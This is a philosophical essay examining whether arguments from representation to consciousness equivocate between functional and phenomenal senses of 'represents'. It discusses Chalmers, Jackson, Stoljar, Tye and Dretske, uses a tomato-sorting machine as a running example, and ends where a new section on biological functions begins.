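# Functional and Phenomenal Representation: The Equivocation in Arguments from Representation to Consciousness

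## Consciousness, representation and the gap between function and experience

When philosophers of mind say that a system represents something, they may mean either functional or phenomenal representation. Roughly, a system functionally represents something when it responds to that thing or behaves in a way that suits it, as a thermostat does when it switches on the heating in a cold room. A system phenomenally represents something when it has a conscious experience as of that thing, as a person does when looking at a ripe tomato. David Chalmers drew the distinction in *Consciousness and its Place in Nature* (2003) to block an argument for materialism, the view that the mind is wholly physical. Some materialists hope to explain representation by what a system does, and then to explain consciousness as a kind of representation. Chalmers objected that "representation" has the functional sense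 in the first step and the phenomenal sense in the second.

To judge that objection, one needs to know why anyone would think a full account of what a system does could leave out its experience.

### Experience and function

The word "conscious" has several uses. A nurse who reports that a patient is conscious may mean only that the patient is awake and answers questions. In *What is it like to be a bat?*, Nagel (1974) instead calls an organism conscious if there is something it is like to be that organism. He assumes that perceiving by sonar is like something for a bat, although no human can imagine what. Philosophers call consciousness in this sense phenomenal consciousness, or experience. The phenomenal character of a state is what it is like to be in that state, so a toothache and the sight of a green lawn differ in phenomenal character.

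In this debate, a function is a causal role in producing behaviour. Chalmers defined the word this way in *Facing Up to the Problem of Consciousness* (1995), adding that he did not mean a thing's purpose. When a driver approaches a red traffic light, the light causes some state in her, and that state causes her to brake. A description of the state's causes and effects is a description of its function. The driver also has an experience of red, and philosophers disagree about whether the description of the function already covers that experience.

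A reductive explanation accounts for something wholly in terms of lower-level processes. For example, to digest is to break food down and pass the nutrients on to the body, so a physiologist who has found the organs and enzymes that do this has explained digestion, even if other animals do it differently. Such an explanation has two parts, a functional analysis and an empirical discovery of what performs the function. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Hard Problem of Consciousness* uses the example of the gene. By analysis, a gene is the unit of hereditary transmission. Empirical work then showed that regions of DNA do the transmitting, so genes are regions of DNA. Without the analysis, we could not conclude this from the discovery.

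Chalmers listed seven "easy problems" of consciousness: how a system discriminates and reacts to stimuli, integrates information, reports its mental states, gets access to its own internal states, focuses attention, and controls behaviour deliberately, and how waking differs from sleep. He called them easy because each requires explaining a function, though he guessed that the empirical work would take a century or two. A shopper picking out ripe tomatoes, for example, discriminates the red ones from the green ones, can say that one is red, and guides her hand to it. Explaining the discrimination means finding a mechanism that responds differently to the two colours. Explaining the report means finding the mechanism that makes the result available for speech, and explaining the control means finding the one that uses the result to guide her arm. Someone who accepted all this but complained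 that her ability to report was still unexplained would have misunderstood what "report" means.

The "hard problem" is to explain why any of this comes with experience. Suppose someone now objects that science has explained how the shopper discriminates, integrates and reports the colour, but not why there is something it is like for her to see it. Chalmers claims that this person has misunderstood nothing. He allowed that experience may have a function, even an important one, and Nagel likewise granted that conscious states cause behaviour. Both denied only that the causal role is all that needs explaining. Chalmers illustrated the point with the psychologist Bernard Baars's global workspace theory, which holds that the contents of consciousness are whatever a central "workspace" in the mind broadcasts to its many specialised processors. The theory may well explain why some information is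 available for speech and planning while other information is not. If Baars adds that people experience the information because it is widely available, that still leaves the question of why wide availability should bring experience with it.

From this contrast Chalmers built what he called the explanatory argument. It has two premises:

1. Physical accounts explain structure and function, and nothing beyond them.
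2. An explanation of structure and function is not yet an explanation of consciousness.

It follows that no physical account can explain consciousness. With the further premise that whatever physics cannot explain is not physical, it also follows that materialism is false. The argument depends mostly on its second premise, which two thought experiments support. "Structure" here means arrangement in space and time.

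In philosophy, a zombie is a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of a conscious person that has no experience, so there is nothing it is like to be one. It still sorts tomatoes, stops at red lights and complains of toothache. Hardly anyone thinks that zombies exist. The argument is that the idea of a zombie contains no contradiction, even after long reflection, and that zombies are therefore possible, in which case experience is something over and above the physical facts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many philosophers accept that zombies are conceivable, and some also accept that they are possible.

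The other case comes from Jackson (1982), in *Epiphenomenal Qualia*. Mary is a brilliant scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room with a black-and-white television. She has learned every physical fact about what goes on when people see ripe tomatoes and call them red. When she leaves the room and sees a tomato, she seems to learn what it is like to see red. If so, the physical facts she already knew were not all the facts. Jackson thought this a better argument than the zombie argument, which he thought rests on an intuition about possibility that some people sincerely lack. He later gave up his argument in *Postscript on Qualia*, holding that, despite appearances, the redness of our reds can in principle be deduced from enough physical information.

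### Two gaps and two kinds of materialist

Philosophers use the notion of a priori entailment to make precise the idea of what Mary could work out. A truth P a priori entails a truth Q when a person can know by reasoning alone that if P is true, then Q is true. For example, if the third row of a theatre is full, a seating plan and a complete list of who is sitting in which seat a priori entail that it is full. Now let P be the complete microphysical truth about the universe and Q some truth about experience, such as that a certain person has a toothache. If Mary could not reason from P to truths like Q, or if P together with the denial of Q describes a coherent zombie world, then P does not a priori entail Q. This apparent failure of entailment is the epistemic gap. Chalmers thinks that no such gap arises for water or genes, because Mary could work out from P which stuff flows in rivers and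 which molecules carry heredity, and that would settle the facts about water and genes.

An ontological gap would be a difference in the world itself. Philosophers widely agree that materialism, with minor qualifications, requires P to necessitate every truth. P necessitates Q when P could not have held without Q, so there is an ontological gap if the universe could have had exactly the physical make-up it has but no experience. Chalmers illustrates this with an image from the philosopher Saul Kripke, in which God, after creating all the physical processes, would have had further work to do to ensure that there was consciousness.

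The explanatory argument, the zombie argument and the Mary argument all begin with an epistemic gap and infer an ontological one. This inference needs defending, because a necessary connection can hold even when reflection on the concepts alone does not reveal it. Kripke argued, for example, that water is necessarily H2O, though chemists had to discover this empirically. Nagel thought that nobody yet has a conception of how physicalism (another name for materialism) could be true, but he did not conclude that it is false.

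Chalmers classifies materialists by which step of the argument against materialism they reject. A type-A materialist holds that there is no epistemic gap, or that reflection closes it. On this view, zombies are not conceivable on reflection, and Mary gains at most an ability when she leaves her room, such as recognising red by sight. Type-A materialists believe that explaining the functions explains everything, so they reject the second premise of the explanatory argument. Chalmers uses "functions" broadly. Some philosophers think that consciousness depends on a state's causal history and its relations to the environment, and may therefore say they reject functionalism. Chalmers still counts them as type-A, because he thinks the same question about experience arises whether the causal story is confined to the head or includes the environment and the past.

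A type-B materialist holds that the epistemic gap is real and that consciousness is physical all the same. Zombies are conceivable and impossible. Mary does learn something, but what she learns is an old fact in a new way. Type-B materialists usually offer the identity of water with H2O as their model: two concepts, one thing, and an empirical discovery that joins them. They can concede that no one will ever deduce experience from a physical description, and deny only that anything nonphysical follows. Chalmers replies that the complete physical truth does allow one to deduce that water is H2O, so that the model does not fit, and that an identity which nobody can deduce from anything more basic looks very like a fundamental law of nature under another name. (He also describes a type-C materialist, who grants that the gap is deep and expects somebody eventually to close it.)

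Chalmers opposes materialism, and type-A materialists think his first mistake is separating the hard problem from the easy ones. Dennett (1996), in *Facing Backwards on the Problem of Consciousness*, imagined a vitalist, who believes that life requires some special ingredient, telling biologists that they have explained reproduction, growth and metabolism but not life itself. Dennett argued that Chalmers makes the same mistake, because if you subtract everything your consciousness does, including all the delight, distraction and recollection, nothing remains to explain. Dennett (2018), in *Facing up to the hard question of consciousness*, still called the hard problem a chimera.

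Chalmers answers that real vitalists doubted whether physical mechanisms could perform the functions of living things, and that their doubts ended when biologists found the mechanisms. They never claimed to have noticed anything beyond the functions that needed explaining. Dennett thinks the same is true of people who are puzzled by consciousness, whether they realise it or not. Chalmers admits that the debate usually comes down to intuition, but says that most people, and most materialists, share his. A type-A materialist who wants to persuade them would therefore benefit from an argument that doesn't begin by asserting that functions are all there is to explain. One such argument would identify something that functions explain and that in turn explains experience, and representation is a candidate.

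### Content, accuracy and representationalism

A town map that marks a footbridge over the river is accurate in that respect if the bridge is there, and inaccurate if a flood has carried it away. The content of a map, or of anything else that represents, is the way it represents things as being, and this content fixes the conditions under which the representation is accurate. Beliefs have content too. A visitor's belief that there is a footbridge by the mill is true if the bridge is there and false otherwise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Contents of Perception* compares content in this sense to the contents of a newspaper story rather than the contents of a bucket. Content is what the story conveys. It need not be inside anything, and it need not be about anything real, since people have beliefs about Pegasus.

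Visual experiences seem to fit the same pattern. A red fish may look blue to someone, or she may see a fish in a mirror she hasn't noticed, so that it looks as if it is in front of her when it is behind her. Most people would say that her experience is inaccurate. The fact that it may mislead her does not prove this, since a car in the driveway can mislead a visitor into thinking that the neighbour is at home, and nobody calls the car inaccurate. But unlike with the car, people have firm intuitions about how the world would have to be for the experience to be correct (the fish would have to be blue). Some philosophers still disagree. Charles Travis, for example, argues that an experience merely presents a piece of one's surroundings, and that only what one takes those surroundings to be can be right or wrong. This is a minority position, and both sides in the dispute over representation and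 consciousness generally assume that experiences have contents.

Accurate representation alone does not establish whether a thing has experience. A paper map has content but no experience. A person can believe for years that there is a bridge by the mill without thinking about it, and during that time there is nothing it is like for her to believe it. Bourget and Mendelovici (2013), in *Tracking representationalism*, make the point with four states that arguably all represent the same shade of red: seeing it, thinking about it, having a standing belief about it, and registering it without awareness at an early stage of visual processing. The last two have no phenomenal character, and seeing red is very different from thinking about it. Philosophers who want to explain experience by representation therefore usually appeal to both the content and the manner of representation, which is the way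 a state represents that content (visually, in belief, consciously, unconsciously).

Representationalism is the view that phenomenal character is identical with representing a certain content in a certain manner. On this view, what it is like to see a tomato just is visually representing a red, round, shiny thing in front of one, with whatever further conditions the manner includes. This is much stronger than the claim that experiences have contents, which few deny of vision. A philosopher can accept that weaker claim and still hold that experience also has some quality of its own that represents nothing, but a representationalist must deny that there is any such quality.

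The view has roots in the 1960s, but many materialists adopted it in the 1990s, among them Gilbert Harman, Fred Dretske, Michael Tye and William Lycan. One attraction was that it answered an old argument against materialism, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Representational Theories of Consciousness* (2000) lays out. A red flash bulb goes off and leaves Bertie with a green after-image. He is experiencing something green, but there is nothing green in front of him and surely nothing green inside his skull. If the green thing were physical, it would have to be in one of those places, so Bertie's experience seems to contain something nonphysical. A representationalist replies that Bertie is visually representing a green blob in the room, and that his experience is inaccurate. "There is something green that he experiences" is true only in the sense that there is something a child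 believes in when she believes in Santa Claus. The blob does not exist, so it does not have to be located anywhere.

The larger attraction was that representation looked easier to explain physically than experience did. Nobody had much idea how to explain the look of red in terms of neurons, but philosophers had some ideas about how one physical thing could be about another: it might detect that thing, carry information about it, or have the function of indicating it. A scientist can describe these relations without mentioning experience. If they suffice for content, and if the manner of representation is also a matter of what a state does in the system or how it evolved, then a physical account of representation is already an account of experience. Reductive representationalism is the version of the view that specifies content, manner and representation itself without mentioning experience.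 Dretske and Tye each developed a form of it.

Dretske, Tye and Lycan may not have been making the same claim, however. Chalmers classes Dretske as a type-A materialist and Tye and Lycan as type-B, whereas the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy groups Dretske and Tye together as "strong" reductionists, who hold that the reductive account leaves nothing unexplained. The classification matters because type-B materialists do not claim that anyone could deduce the experience from the representation.

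A representationalist need not be a materialist. Chalmers has defended a version of representationalism in which phenomenal character is a matter of representing certain contents in a certain manner, but he holds that this manner is itself phenomenal and that no functional account captures it. He and Dretske can thus agree that to see red is to represent red in a special way, but disagree about whether any description of what the system does would include that way of representing.

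## The argument from representation and where it equivocates

Chalmers complained that direct arguments for type-A materialism are "surprisingly hard to find", and that many of them assume their conclusion. Georges Rey, for example, argued that we have no reason to believe in qualia (the properties that make up phenomenal character), since we can explain behaviour without them. This argument works only if behaviour is all that needs explaining. Dennett builds his theory on what people report about their experiences, and Chalmers suspects him of assuming that only the reports need explaining, while his opponents think the experiences do too.

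An argument by way of representation looks more promising. One premise links functions to representation and the other links representation to consciousness, so neither states outright that functions explain consciousness.

### Two steps from functions to consciousness

In its general form, the argument picks out some intermediate thing X and runs as follows:

1. Explaining the functions suffices to explain X.
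2. Explaining X suffices to explain consciousness.
3. So explaining the functions suffices to explain consciousness.

If X is representation, both premises have something to be said for them.

Suppose a packing plant has a machine that sorts tomatoes. A sensor measures the red and green light that each tomato reflects, and a circuit compares the two readings. If there is enough red, the voltage in the circuit rises and opens a flap, and the tomato drops into the crate for ripe ones. The engineer who built the machine says that the high voltage represents a red tomato. She means that red tomatoes cause the high voltage and that the high voltage sends them to the right crate. Philosophers disagree about exactly which causal facts matter for content, but once we know all the causal facts, there seems to be nothing more to explain about how the machine represents tomatoes.

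The same may be true of much representation in people. Stoljar (2002), in *The Consequences of Intentionalism*, points out that we have no counterpart of the Mary argument or the zombie argument for representation that has nothing to do with experience. Philosophers do ask how physical facts could determine what a word or a thought is about, but they usually take for granted that the physical facts do determine it.

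Ruth sorts tomatoes by eye at the next belt. If we ask her what it is like to see a ripe one coming, she will probably say that the tomato is red, round and a little shiny. Bourget and Mendelovici describe a well-known argument for representationalism, due to Harman and Tye, that starts from this kind of observation. When we attend to our experiences, the only qualities we notice seem to belong to the things we are seeing, even if we are hallucinating and those things do not exist. A representationalist might conclude that Ruth's experience is nothing more than her visually representing a red, round, shiny thing. If so, explaining why she represents the tomato in that way would also explain her experience.

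### Two meanings of "represents"

Chalmers replied that "represents" can mean either functional or phenomenal representation. To phenomenally represent a thing is to have a conscious experience as of it, while to functionally represent it is only to respond to it, behave appropriately for it, or both. These definitions are rough, but his objection depends only on this difference.

The machine functionally represents red tomatoes. Ruth does too, since she spots them and puts them in the right crate, but she also phenomenally represents them, because she has an experience as of a red tomato. Functional representation is therefore not limited to machines. Ruth represents the tomato in both senses in a single glance, which is partly why it is so easy to slide from one meaning to the other. The distinction also doesn't imply that the machine has no experience. Hardly anyone thinks it has, but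 if somebody did, we could not settle the disagreement by pointing to the flap.

An argument equivocates when it relies on a word meaning one thing in one premise and something else in another. For example, someone might argue that feathers are light and nothing light is dark, so no feathers are dark. Both premises are true if "light" means "not heavy" in the first and "pale" in the second, but then the conclusion doesn't follow, and it is false because crows have black feathers. If "light" means the same thing in both premises, one of them is false.

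Here is what happens when we hold the meaning of "represents" fixed in the same way:

| Meaning of "represents" | Does explaining functions explain representation? | Does explaining representation explain consciousness? |
|---|---|---|
| Functional in both premises | Yes. The engineer explains how the machine represents red tomatoes by describing the sensor, the circuit and the flap. | Not without further argument. Her description leaves open whether the machine experiences anything. |
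| Phenomenal in both premises | Not without further argument. A description of how Ruth responds to the tomato leaves open why she has an experience of it. | Yes. To explain why Ruth has an experience as of a red tomato is to explain an experience. |
| Functional, then phenomenal | Yes. | Yes, but the conclusion no longer follows. |

Chalmers concluded that the epistemic gap "remains as wide as ever" whichever meaning of "representation" we choose. He thought that arguments from "perception" or "information" go wrong in a similar way.

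The "yes" for phenomenal representation and consciousness is slightly too strong. It is correct for Ruth and the tomato, but phenomenal representation could explain all of consciousness only if every experience represented something, and it is not obvious what a mood such as sudden elation represents. Chalmers doesn't press this point, and his objection does not depend on it.

### The missing premise

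The premises are about explanation, which is a slippery notion. It helps to replace it with a priori entailment, the relation that would have to hold for Mary to work out one truth from another. We can then write the argument with four letters:

- **F** is the complete functional truth about Ruth as she looks at the tomato, including her history and surroundings.
- **Rf** is the truth that Ruth functionally represents a red tomato.
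- **Rp** is the truth that Ruth phenomenally represents a red tomato.
- **C** is the truth that there is something it is like for Ruth to look at the tomato.

F a priori entails Rf, because F includes every fact about how Ruth responds to the tomato, and Rf requires nothing else. Rp a priori entails C, because Ruth can't have an experience as of a red tomato if there is nothing it is like for her. But we can't yet get from F to C, because nothing connects Rf to Rp. We need the bridge premise that the right functional representation suffices for phenomenal representation. Here, that would mean that Rf a priori entails Rp.

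With the bridge premise, the argument is valid. Suppose someone knows by reasoning alone that if F then Rf, if Rf then Rp, and if Rp then C. She can then infer, also by reasoning alone, that if F then C, which is what it means for F to a priori entail C.

The argument also works in reverse. If F does not a priori entail C, then at least one of the three links is not a priori. The links from F to Rf and from Rp to C are secure, so it must be the bridge. Anyone who doubts that F a priori entails C must therefore doubt an a priori bridge at least as much. If you think there is a one in ten chance that the entailment holds, you cannot consistently give the a priori bridge a better chance than that.

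Anyone who finds zombies conceivable has already conceived of Rf without Rp. Ruth's zombie twin sorts tomatoes exactly as Ruth does, so it functionally represents them, but there is nothing it is like to be the twin, so it does not phenomenally represent them.

In one way this is unsurprising, because anyone who rejects the conclusion of a valid argument has to reject one of its premises. Valid arguments still change people's minds, because people often have reasons to believe the premises that don't depend on their view of the conclusion. So the question is whether we have such a reason to believe the bridge premise. The sorting machine gives us a reason to think that functions explain functional representation, and Ruth's description of what she sees gives us a reason to think that her experience consists in phenomenal representation. Those were our reasons for the original two premises,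 but neither bears on whether functional representation suffices for phenomenal representation.

Chalmers (2004), in *The Representational Character of Experience*, made a similar complaint about Dretske and Tye. He shares their representationalism, but he says they hardly argue for the further claim they need, that a state's functional role makes it a phenomenal representation rather than an unconscious one. Tye's main defence is that his functional criterion gives the right answer in cases such as blindsight, where people with brain damage respond to things they say they cannot see. Chalmers notes that this falls well short of a reduction. The criterion would also give the right answers if experience were distinct from the functions but always accompanied them.

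Someone can reject the bridge from Rf and still think that F a priori entails C, since F includes much more than Rf. A type-A materialist might think, for instance, that Ruth would have no experience unless she also monitored her own states, and so want a bridge premise that starts from something richer than Rf. The proof also concerns only an a priori bridge. A type-B materialist can say that functional representation necessitates phenomenal representation, although nobody could discover this by reasoning alone. It would follow that F necessitates C, but not that anyone could deduce C from F, so someone can doubt the deduction without doubting this bridge.

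### Stoljar's version

At about the same time, Stoljar criticised a closely related argument about necessity rather than explanation, which he called the transitivity argument. Its first premise is that experiences that represent the same things in the same way must have the same phenomenal character. Its second is that physically identical experiences must represent the same things in the same way. It follows that physically identical experiences must have the same phenomenal character. Stoljar counts an experience's functional role as part of the way it represents. Otherwise the first premise would be too easy to refute, since picturing a red tomato might have the same content as seeing one but feels different.

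Stoljar thinks this argument equivocates too, but he finds the ambiguity in the content. Suppose a tomato looks red to Ruth (his own example is a book). Which property does "red" stand for when we describe her experience this way?

One answer is that red is a physical property, such as a disposition to reflect certain wavelengths of light. If so, it is plausible that physically identical experiences represent the same colours. But Stoljar thinks that experiences with the same content can then differ in phenomenal character, and he uses a case from Ned Block to support this. Fred has normal vision until he gets a device that inverts the colours he sees. Grass now looks to him the way tomatoes used to look, and he calls it red. Thirty years later he has got used to this and calls grass green again, although he remembers that it once looked different. Finally he loses that memory. He now responds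 to grass just as he did before he got the device, and his experience seems to represent the same physical property as it did then, but grass still looks to him the way tomatoes used to look.

Stoljar calls this a decisive counterexample. That seems too strong, because whether the case succeeds depends on how a state gets its content. Suppose a state represents whatever it evolved to indicate. The state that grass now produces in Fred evolved to indicate red things, so it still represents red, and its content differs from that of his old experiences of grass. Bourget and Mendelovici note that a similar case of Block's does not refute theories of this kind. A representationalist can therefore keep the premise if she accepts that Fred will misperceive the color of grass for the rest of his life.

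Another answer is that being red is being disposed to look red to normal people in normal conditions. To represent a tomato as red is then to represent it as disposed to produce experiences with a certain phenomenal character. On this view, it is plausible that experiences with the same content have the same phenomenal character. But if Mary could not work out from the physical facts what it is like to see red, she also could not work out whether Ruth's experience represents the tomato as disposed to produce that character. Stoljar says the same about a third view, on which colours are simple properties that are spread over surfaces and cannot be reduced to anything in physics. If the Mary argument is a good reason to doubt that the physical facts determine phenomenal character, it is an equally good reason to doubt that they determine whether Ruth's experience represents one of these simple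 properties.

Stoljar argues that even if representation in general raises no hard problem, some particular cases of it may, and these may be the cases that involve phenomenal character. This is a reply to the objection that it shouldn't matter which property we choose, because representing is a relation, and if there is no special difficulty about how a physical thing could represent a reflectance, there should be none about how it could represent a simple colour.

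If he is right, an account of representation can tacitly rely on experience in more than one place. According to Chalmers, a reductive representationalist must say what it is to represent something, specify the contents of experience, and specify the manner in which experience represents those contents, all without mentioning experience. Chalmers's charge of equivocation mostly concerns the manner, and Stoljar's concerns the contents.

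### Who argues this way?

When Chalmers criticizes the argument from representation, he doesn't name anyone who gives it, and says only that people often hold both of its premises. But examples are easy to find. Bourget and Mendelovici call the approach of Lycan, Dretske and Tye a "two-step strategy" for explaining consciousness physically. Lycan writes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that a representationalist theory of consciousness aims "to extend the treatment of intentionality to that of consciousness", where intentionality is the aboutness of mental states. He adds that many representationalists want to reduce sensory qualities to intentionality because they find intentionality "the more materialistically tractable of the two". Berger, in *A Defense of Holistic Representationalism*, says that if we can give a naturalistic account of perceptual representation, "it seems that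 we can thereby naturalize qualitative character", and he cites Kriegel, and Cutter and Tye, for the same thought.

Some of these remarks are weaker than they seem. Following Adam Pautz, Berger distinguishes two questions: why a perceptual representation is conscious and not subliminal, and why an experience has its particular quality, such as reddish and not greenish. His remark is about the second question, and he remains neutral on the first. Someone could explain in functional terms why one of Ruth's states represents red and not green, and leave another theory to explain why the state is conscious, without equivocating. But this wouldn't solve the hard problem, which would be left to the other theory.

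Representationalists also recognise that a thing can represent red without having any experience. Lycan points out that you can represent redness by saying "red" aloud, sending the word in Morse code or pointing to a colour chip. For something to look red to a subject, he says, the representation must be visual and produced by a normal human visual system or something functionally like one. Similarly, in a passage that Bourget and Mendelovici quote, Tye identified phenomenal character with the content of a representation only where that content satisfies extra requirements. So these philosophers need not say that the sorting machine is conscious. But the extra requirements are themselves a matter of function or evolutionary history. These philosophers therefore still need a bridge premise, namely that representing red and meeting those requirements suffices for phenomenal representation.

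Frank Jackson, who invented Mary, is the clearest example of someone who argues in the way Chalmers describes. In *Does representationalism undermine the knowledge argument?* (2006), Torin Alter reports that Jackson came to think that the Mary argument rests on a false picture of sensory experience, that phenomenal states are just representational states, and that we can explain mental representation physically. According to Closer to Truth's *Jackson's Representationalism and the Knowledge Argument*, he holds that the way an experience represents things exhausts its experiential nature, and that this undermines the claim that Mary learns new truths when she leaves her room. In *The Knowledge Argument Meets Representationalism about Colour Experience* (2019), Jackson compares the change in Mary to the difference between watching films in black and white and in colour. He says everyone agrees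 about that much, so a materialist reply should start from a plausible view of the experiences she has for the first time. He still defended the representationalist reply in *Does Representationalism Offer a Reply to the Knowledge Argument?* (2024), where he also agreed with Alter that materialists should think the truths about experience are deducible a priori from the physical truths.

Jackson therefore needs an a priori link from functional to phenomenal representation. In her room, Mary knows everything about how people outside respond to tomatoes, so she knows that they functionally represent tomatoes as red. If they represent tomatoes as red only in that sense, she already knows how they represent them, but people who think she has something to learn will deny that this is all there is to the experience of those outside. If those outside represent tomatoes as red in the phenomenal sense,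 that may well be all there is to their experience, but Jackson then has to show that Mary could work out from her physical knowledge that they represent tomatoes in that sense. Alter similarly argued that representationalism gives us no reason to reject the Mary argument, even if there is nothing to phenomenal character beyond representation.

The charge of equivocation affects other representationalists differently depending on whether they are type-A or type-B materialists. Chalmers presents the argument from representation as an argument for type-A materialism. He lists Dretske and Harman as type-A, so they need a way to deduce experience from functions, and the charge applies to them directly if they rely on representation to provide it. But he lists Tye and Lycan as type-B, and says that Tye's theory is metaphysically but not epistemically reductive. Tye claims that phenomenal character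 is identical with a property we can specify without mentioning experience, but not that anyone could know this a priori. He can therefore agree with Chalmers that "represents" has two meanings and that we cannot reason from one to the other, while holding that both pick out the same property. The charge of equivocation does not refute this position, but it does mean that Tye and Lycan cannot expect consciousness to be tractable because representation seemed to be. Only functional representation seemed tractable, and their opponents find it hard to believe the identity that would connect it to consciousness.

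### What the charge leaves open

Showing that an argument equivocates does not show that its conclusion is false. Some feathers are not dark, even though the argument about light things gave us no reason to think so. Stoljar says the transitivity argument is unpersuasive because our reasons for doubting its conclusion are also reasons for doubting one of its premises. He does not say that the conclusion or any premise is false in every sense. Likewise, when Chalmers says the gap is as wide as ever, we should take him to mean that talking about representation has not narrowed it. Perhaps somebody will discover an a priori route from functional to phenomenal representation. Chalmers relies on the zombie and Mary arguments to argue that nobody will, but a philosopher who rejects both can still accept what he says about the word "represents".

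The sorting machine is extremely simple, and adding more functions may seem to narrow the gap. We could build it to learn from its mistakes, combine colour with shape and smell, check its own sensors for faults, remember yesterday's tomatoes, and answer questions about what it is looking at and how confident it is. It would then be much more like Ruth, and some people would begin to wonder whether it was conscious.

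Chalmers counts even subtle and complicated capacities for self-monitoring, report and control as functions, so he thinks explaining them would leave experience unexplained. The derivation above doesn't depend on how complicated the functions are either. If we include the improved machine's functions in F and the richer functional representation in Rf, we still need a premise to get from Rf to Rp. An improved machine may give us better evidence of experience, because those capacities accompany experience in people, but having that evidence isn't the same as being able to deduce experience from the capacities.

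This answer shows that adding functions doesn't automatically supply the bridge, but it leaves open whether some set of functions could. A type-A materialist may say that we can easily imagine the simple machine without experience only because it does so little, and that imagining Ruth without experience would be harder if we could keep everything she does in mind at once. The sorting machine therefore illustrates functional representation well, but it is poor evidence that functional representation can never suffice for experience. The zombie is a better test case because it has every function that Ruth has, though type-A materialists deny that we can really conceive of one.

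This leads to a second objection, that Chalmers begs the question. He says that "represents" has a functional meaning and a phenomenal meaning. But a type-A materialist thinks that for Ruth to have an experience as of a tomato just is for her to represent it functionally in a sufficiently sophisticated way, so a full description of what her state does also describes her experience. If so, Rf and Rp are the same thing when Rf is rich enough, and Chalmers can claim a gap between them only by assuming that experience is more than function.

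The best reply is that the argument from representation was meant to persuade people who doubt that functions explain experience. They will agree that functions explain functional representation, and they may agree that phenomenal representation explains experience. But telling them that phenomenal representation is just a sophisticated kind of functional representation amounts to telling them that experience is functional, which is what they doubted. This may be true, but they need an argument for it. Chalmers doesn't have to prove it false to point out that nobody has given them one.

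But if Chalmers used the distinction to argue that materialism is false, he would have to show that no functional truth could entail phenomenal representation a priori. A type-A materialist could fairly ask him to do so without relying on intuitions about zombies that she does not share.

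## Functional representation

Chalmers roughly defines functional representation as responding to a thing or behaving appropriately for it. If representation is only this, the first premise of the argument from representation looks almost trivial. But responses can be mistaken. If Ruth puts a green tomato in the crate for ripe ones because the light is poor, we want to say that she mistakenly represented it as red. It isn't obvious how we could learn this from a list of the things she responds to, because she responded to a green tomato.

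Philosophers have tried to explain, without presupposing any representation, what makes a state represent something, what fixes its content, and how it can be in error. *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content* (Buckner, 2022) places the heyday of this project between 1980 and 1995. Some philosophers began with the first half of Chalmers's definition and asked what a state responds to. Others began with the second half and asked what must be true for the resulting behaviour to succeed. Functional-role theorists used both halves and everything that happens in between.

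### Responding: information and indication

Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, started from the idea that one thing carries information about another when the first depends lawfully on the second. A thermometer carries information about its room's temperature because its reading would have been different if the room had been colder. It carries none about the room next door, even if both rooms happen to be equally warm.

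Dretske defined the relation in terms of probability. A signal carries the information that a thing is F if the probability that the thing is F is 1 given the signal, and less than 1 without it. (Both probabilities take into account what the receiver already knows.)

This definition is very demanding. Suppose that equal numbers of red and green tomatoes reach the sorting machine, and that the circuit fires, opening the flap, for 98% of the red ones and 3% of the green ones. In a run of 2,000 tomatoes, it will fire for about 980 red ones and 30 green ones, so when it fires, the tomato is red about 97% of the time. That may be accurate enough for the engineer, but on Dretske's definition the firing does not carry the information that the tomato is red.

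Dretske required certainty rather than 97% partly because he thought information should be enough for knowledge. If a bag holds 94 red balls and 6 white ones and you draw one without looking, you don't know that it is red, and Dretske saw no principled place to set a threshold between 94% and certainty. He also thought information should survive copying. Suppose a lamp in the manager's office is meant to light up whenever the flap opens, but it is faulty, and when it is lit the flap has opened only 97% of the time. A lit lamp then means a red tomato only about 94% of the time. If the threshold were 95%, the lamp would carry the information that the flap had opened, and the flap's opening would carry the information that the tomato was red, but the lamp would not carry the information that the tomato was red. A threshold below certainty would also let a signal carry the information that a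 tomato is red, and the information that it is large, without carrying the information that it is both.

The 97% also depends on the share of tomatoes in the crop that are red. If only one in ten were red, the same machine would be right only 78% of the time when it fired. On a theory with a threshold of 95%, this seasonal change in the crop would stop the firing from carrying the information that a tomato is red, even though the machine had not changed.

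A perfect machine would meet Dretske's standard, but a deeper problem would remain, because information in his sense is never false. If a firing carries the information that the tomato is red, then the tomato is red. A representation must be capable of inaccuracy, so representing requires more than carrying information.

On Dretske's first solution, a state's content is the information it developed to carry during learning. Suppose that a supervisor trains Ruth in good light, and a state of her brain comes to carry the information that a tomato is red. If a green tomato produces that state at dusk a month later, Ruth has a false belief. But a green tomato held up at dusk during the training would probably have produced the same state. If so, the state never carried the information that the tomato was red. At best it carried the information that the tomato was red or it was dusk, so Ruth's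 later belief is not false. This objection, known as the disjunction problem, is due to Jerry Fodor. Mendelovici and Bourget illustrate it in *Naturalizing intentionality* with a cow that causes someone to think of a horse on a dark night. Buckner adds that real learners make mistakes throughout their training and go on improving for decades, so there may never be a period in which a state correlates perfectly with what it represents.

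Dretske later used a weaker notion, that of a natural sign. In Feser's (2010) summary of Dretske's article "Misrepresentation", a natural sign is a more or less reliable indicator of whatever typically causes it, as spots on the face are of measles. The machine's firing is a natural sign of red tomatoes. Dretske added functions to get from natural signs to representation. On the account that Stich summarises, when an internal state comes to control a movement because it indicates something, it thereby acquires the function of indicating that thing. An indicator with such a function is a representation.

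The engineer's machine is a poor example of this, because its circuit has the function of indicating red tomatoes only because she wanted it to, and a want is a mental state with content. Suppose she builds another machine with ten sensors that measure colour, weight, size and so on, any of which can open the flap. A device downstream measures the sugar in the tomatoes that went into the crate. When the sugar is high, the machine strengthens the links between the flap and the sensors that were active. After a few weeks the colour sensor controls the flap. The engineer chose the reward but not the sensor, and in an animal the reward would have come from natural selection.

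Defining representation by function makes error possible. Just as a damaged heart still has the function of pumping blood, the colour sensor still has the function of indicating red tomatoes when it fires for a green one. That firing is a misrepresentation because the sensor fails to indicate a red tomato, which is the function that explains why it controls the flap.

Fodor tried to allow for error without appealing to functions or the past. Horses cause the mental representation HORSE, and so do some ponies. Fodor suggested that the second connection depends on the first, since ponies would stop causing HORSE if horses did, but horses would still cause HORSE if ponies stopped. HORSE therefore represents horses, and applying it to a pony is a mistake. One objection is that horses cause HORSE only through the patterns of light they produce on the retina. If those patterns stopped causing HORSE,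 horses would too, so by Fodor's test HORSE seems to represent patterns of light.

### Behaving appropriately: biological functions

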